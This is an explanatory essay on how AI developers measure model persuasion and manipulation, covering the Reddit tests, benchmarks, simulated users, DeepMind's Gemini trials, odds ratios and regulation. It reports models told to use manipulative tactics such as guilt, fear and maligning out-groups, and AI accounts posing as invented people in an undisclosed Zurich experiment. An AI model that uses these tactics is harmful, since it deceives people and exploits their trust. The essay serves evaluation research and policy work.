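Before releasing a model, a developer has to predict how much harm people could do with it and how much it could do on its own. Companies test persuasion in four main ways. They ask people to rate arguments written by the model, run automated benchmarks (sets of tasks that a computer scores), have the model talk to simulated users, and run trials in which it talks to real people. Trials with real people give the best evidence, but they are slow, and for ethical reasons they stop far short of causing the harms that worry lawmakers.

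### Two tests on one Reddit forum

OpenAI used to test its models on posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. A model wrote replies to the posts, and human raters compared their persuasiveness with that of forum members' replies. In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI placed o1 and the older GPT-4o at around the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies. It saw no clear sign of superhuman persuasion, which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

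Asking raters to score how persuasive a reply to a post seems is quick and harms nobody, but it doesn't measure whether the reply changes anyone's mind. A rater who already agreed with the reply can give it full marks, and the person who wrote the original post never sees the reply.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on the same forum by posting more than 1,000 AI-written comments in real discussions without telling anyone that AI had written them. Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that the most successful version of the AI ranked at about the 99th percentile of users.

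Both tests included GPT-4o, so better models cannot fully explain the gap. The Zurich accounts could post invented life stories, and some tailored their comments to the age, sex and politics that a model had guessed from a person's earlier posts. The human comparison was also easier to beat, because many forum comments are quick, low-effort remarks. A developer could have reported superhuman ability or none, depending on whether it ran only the live test or only the rating test.

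But companies could not routinely run live tests like this one. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. The accounts' invented identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so people may have taken advice on painful subjects from someone who did not exist. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, but they later decided not to publish. They were right that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Ethics committees will usually insist on consent anyway, so developers have to accept less realistic tests.

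### Benchmarks and simulated users

Automated benchmarks avoid the problem of consent because no people take part. Some test whether a model can recognise manipulation. For example, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) used 401 examples to test whether six models could pick out harmful replies. A model that scores well might be good at warning users about manipulation, but the score is not direct evidence of whether it could manipulate them.

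Others count how often a model tries to persuade people of something harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests from August 2025 in which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade on nearly all controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on unambiguously harmful ones. In a similar test, outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that few of the replies were overtly harmful. Such tests help a developer decide whether to train a model to refuse more requests. However, they don't measure how persuasive the replies are, which matters more to a terrorist recruiter who gets even one message from the model.

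The only manipulation test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is a version of Make-me-say, a codeword game that researchers suggested as a persuasion test in 2023. Grok has 15 turns to get an older, smaller model to say a codeword. Grok may not use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. Because Grok 4.20 did badly at such a simple test, xAI does not believe that the model poses significant risks through advanced persuasion.

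That conclusion doesn't follow, because a manipulator can be dangerous without being good at this game. A swindler does not need to steer anyone towards a secret word, and a model might lose just because it gives the word away too easily. A word game between two models also has little in common with the dangers xAI describes, which are large-scale disinformation and damage to society's ability to judge what is true.

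Simulated users are more realistic. Akbulut and colleagues had a model play people with more or less knowledge of a policy and more or less resistance to advice. No real person could be hurt, so the researchers could push the tested model to behave worse than they would have allowed in a trial with real people. But when they asked for manipulative tactics, the tested model used them in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people.

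Simulated users are even less useful for measuring whether persuasion succeeds. The researchers instructed some of them to accept advice readily and others to challenge it, so a change of mind may reflect the instructions more than the argument.

Counting manipulative tactics is difficult. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to do it, and the model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include borderline cases. On a small sample, its agreement with experts' labels was only 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less. A company could therefore appear to halve its model's manipulation rate just by changing who or what does the labeling.

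### Google DeepMind's trials with people

The most thorough attempt by an AI company to measure manipulation is the study by Akbulut and colleagues. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. Britain, the United States and India each had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of roughly equal size. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The second talked to the model, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third talked to a model that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after reading the cards or talking to the model.

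The researchers then asked people to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their investment choice. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a nutritional supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

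The table shows how many people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model did best in finance, perhaps because people could ask it about details they did not understand. In health, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. Among people who already leaned its way, 50% moved much further in that direction, compared with 58% of those who read cards. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, which may be a side effect of its safety training. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing, because they looked like reviews from other users, while the finance cards looked like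 analysts' opinions. A different set of cards could therefore have made the same model look more or less persuasive.

Effects on action were mostly smaller. In the policy experiments, 34% of those who read cards signed the petition, compared with 39% and 40% of the two groups that talked to the model. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their opinions. These comparisons don't show that AI in particular has more influence in one country than in another, because they combined people who had talked to the model with people who had only read cards, and because the policies and funds varied by country. Still, given these differences,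 a company that tests only British volunteers should not assume the results hold in India.

On policy questions, the model used manipulative tactics far more often when told to, but was hardly more successful. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these results do not prove that such appeals backfire.

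The instruction to manipulate did increase persuasion on some of the study's measures. In health, it raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%. In finance, it raised the share of people who moved much further towards a fund they already preferred from 42% to 49%. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy experiments, so they could not check whether more frequent manipulation explains these increases. A developer should measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it persuades people, because neither reliably predicts the other.

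### What an odds ratio means

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of people sign a petition without the AI and 40% sign after talking to it, the odds are 0.25 (20/80) and about 0.67 (40/60). Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.67, even though the share of people who signed only doubled.

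An odds ratio also doesn't show how many people changed their behaviour. If only 1% would have signed without the AI, the same odds ratio of 2.67 would raise the share to 2.6%. That is fewer than two extra signatures per hundred people, compared with 20 in the first case.

Even the number of extra people persuaded is not enough to judge whether a catastrophe is likely. If a gang gets $3,000 each from 1% of the people it talks to, it needs about 33 million conversations to find the 333,000 victims required to steal $1 billion. A model that raised the success rate to 2.6% would cut that to about 13 million conversations. But the outcome also depends on whether 13 million people would answer, how soon the banks would notice and whether the gang could move the money, none of which the persuasion trial measured.

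An average can also obscure a model's effect on the people who matter most. A coup might need the support of only seven generals, and a model with little effect on the public might be very good at winning the trust of a few officers over several months. A model that persuades the public might also fail with generals, who may be much harder to fool than paid survey participants.

### Gemini's results and a threshold without a number

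Google DeepMind ran a smaller trial before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Of the 610 British participants, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more persuasive. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold.

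Nobody outside Google DeepMind can check that conclusion, because the company gives no figure for the threshold in either its report or its current framework. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the highest odds ratio for changes of belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and that this was below the alert threshold. Yet in the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the odds ratio for strengthening a belief reached 4.76 with Gemini 3 Pro. If the company had set its alert threshold at 4, whether the model crossed it could have depended on the subject tested.

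The finding about the two models is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose each model talks to 200 people, and the first persuades 50% of them. If the second really persuades 60%, a standard test will miss the difference about half the time. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety researchers should worry more about missed dangers than about false alarms. They want trials large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety at least 95% of the time. A company that wants to claim two models are equally safe should show that any difference falls within a limit it set in advance.

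Setting a danger level for persuasion is harder than running a larger trial. Drug regulators can compare early test results with what later happened to patients, but no one has a comparable record of whether models with known persuasion scores went on to cause disasters. A company could set its danger level at an odds ratio of 3, 5 or 10, but it would have little evidence for choosing one over another.

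### What trials leave out

Researchers cannot let a model try to talk volunteers out of their life savings. Akbulut and colleagues could put only a few dollars at stake, and they acknowledge that they did not test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. Ethics committees would probably exclude people in a mental health crisis from such trials, although these people may be most at risk from a manipulative chatbot.

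Researchers usually test models on safe substitute tasks instead of harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues, writing about dangerous abilities in general, suggest checking whether success at one safe task predicts success at similar ones before using it to predict anything harmful. For fraud, a researcher could test whether a model that gets people to stake a $1 bonus also gets them to donate $20 or share a harmless password. This would be useful evidence, but researchers would still be guessing whether a model that can cause small losses can also cause ruinous ones.

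Another problem is that large trials can take months, while models change from week to week, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. By the time Google DeepMind announced its large study of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, it had already released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's results from its benchmark scores and running full trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. That could work for abilities that rise steadily with general skill, but it may work less well for persuasion, because a model's training and instructions can change its persuasiveness more than its size does.

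The effects of long relationships are even slower to measure. To find out what a companion app does to people's judgement over a year, researchers need at least a year, and the company will probably have replaced the model before they finish. They could start with a version already in use and compare people who keep their normal access with volunteers who agree to use it less. The results would come too late for that model's release but might help with the next one.

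Measuring mass effects requires a different kind of trial because people talk to each other. In an election, a false story could spread from a chatbot's users to other voters, or a sceptical neighbour could stop it from spreading. To detect this, researchers would have to assign whole towns to different versions of a model, but few voters would accept an experiment that might change who governs them.

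Akbulut and colleagues also left out people who use a model as a tool, as a propagandist or scammer often would. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Charity fundraisers could stand in for scammers in such a trial. If fundraisers with AI raised far more than either the fundraisers or the AI alone, a test of the model alone would have underestimated the risk.

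### Why hacking is easier to test

In a typical hacking test, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a computer that the testers have set up, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold for hacking. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks, so the company concluded that it was still below the critical level.

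Persuasion is harder to test than hacking, partly because each attempt needs a new volunteer. A person who has heard an argument cannot simply forget it, whereas testers can reset a computer after every attempt. Testers also cannot copy an electorate and experiment on the copy without hurting anyone, as they can with a company's network.

Google DeepMind also has a better idea of how its test results relate to real damage for hacking than for manipulation. For hacking, it studied more than ten of the most harmful cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of that cost AI might remove. For manipulation, it started from the categories of harm that El-Sayed and colleagues had described and chose the subjects where its experts thought severe harm was least unlikely.

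Researchers could close part of this gap by studying fraud. A large fraud also has stages, such as finding victims, winning their trust, taking the payment and hiding the money. Police records could show what each stage costs, and researchers could then estimate how much money a more persuasive model would save a gang. This approach would be less useful for coups, because they are rare and honest accounts of them are scarce.

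Persuasion is harder to measure than hacking because researchers often cannot tell whether someone changed their mind or only changed their rating to be agreeable. In a hacking test, the testers at least know whether the model broke in, though they still need judgement to interpret the result. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 challenges through shortcuts that the testers had not intended, and experts had to decide whether to count them. Solving a challenge also doesn't show that a model could shut down a power grid.

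### What this means for the law

A court can apply California's criminal-conduct clause without knowing a model's odds ratio. But a large developer still has to estimate the risk of a huge fraud before release, and that estimate involves all the unknowns in the gang example. If the developer decides that persuasion does not need testing, outsiders will have little evidence to challenge that decision.

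The European code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of manipulation risk, even though nobody knows which measurement matters. Companies may therefore choose whatever is easiest to count, such as the exact percentage from a codeword game, even though a rough estimate from a realistic trial would be much more useful.

Regulators could make weak measurements more informative without first agreeing on how much persuasive ability is dangerous. They could require companies to disclose what they compared the model with, how many people took part in the trial, how small an effect it could have detected and what result would have triggered stronger safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes review and register these plans before data collection begins, while restricting access to sensitive details. This would stop a company from changing its threshold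 after seeing the results.

Supporters of explicit coverage can reply that lawmakers should not wait for good tests, because naming a risk leads companies to develop them. Companies have little reason to pay for large trials of a danger they don't have to assess. Google DeepMind's record fits this argument. It added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and tested 610 people that November. In March 2026 it published its testing protocols and a study of more than 10,000 people. Google DeepMind (2026), a post about the study, described these evaluations as the foundation for how the company tests its models. Hacking tests have also improved through use. The company built its 13 harder challenges because it expected models to become too capable for the old ones.

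El-Sayed and colleagues had begun this line of work before the new category existed, so the timing does not prove that the category caused the research. A government institute ran some of the largest persuasion experiments, including work by Hackenburg and colleagues, though no law required it to. Lawmakers could therefore fund better tests directly, whether or not they name persuasion in a law.

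xAI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses, and the only test it reports is the codeword game. Naming the risk got it to run a test, but not one that could reveal much about the danger. A law that names manipulation would need to set a minimum standard for the evidence as well, such as a trial with real people for any major new model.
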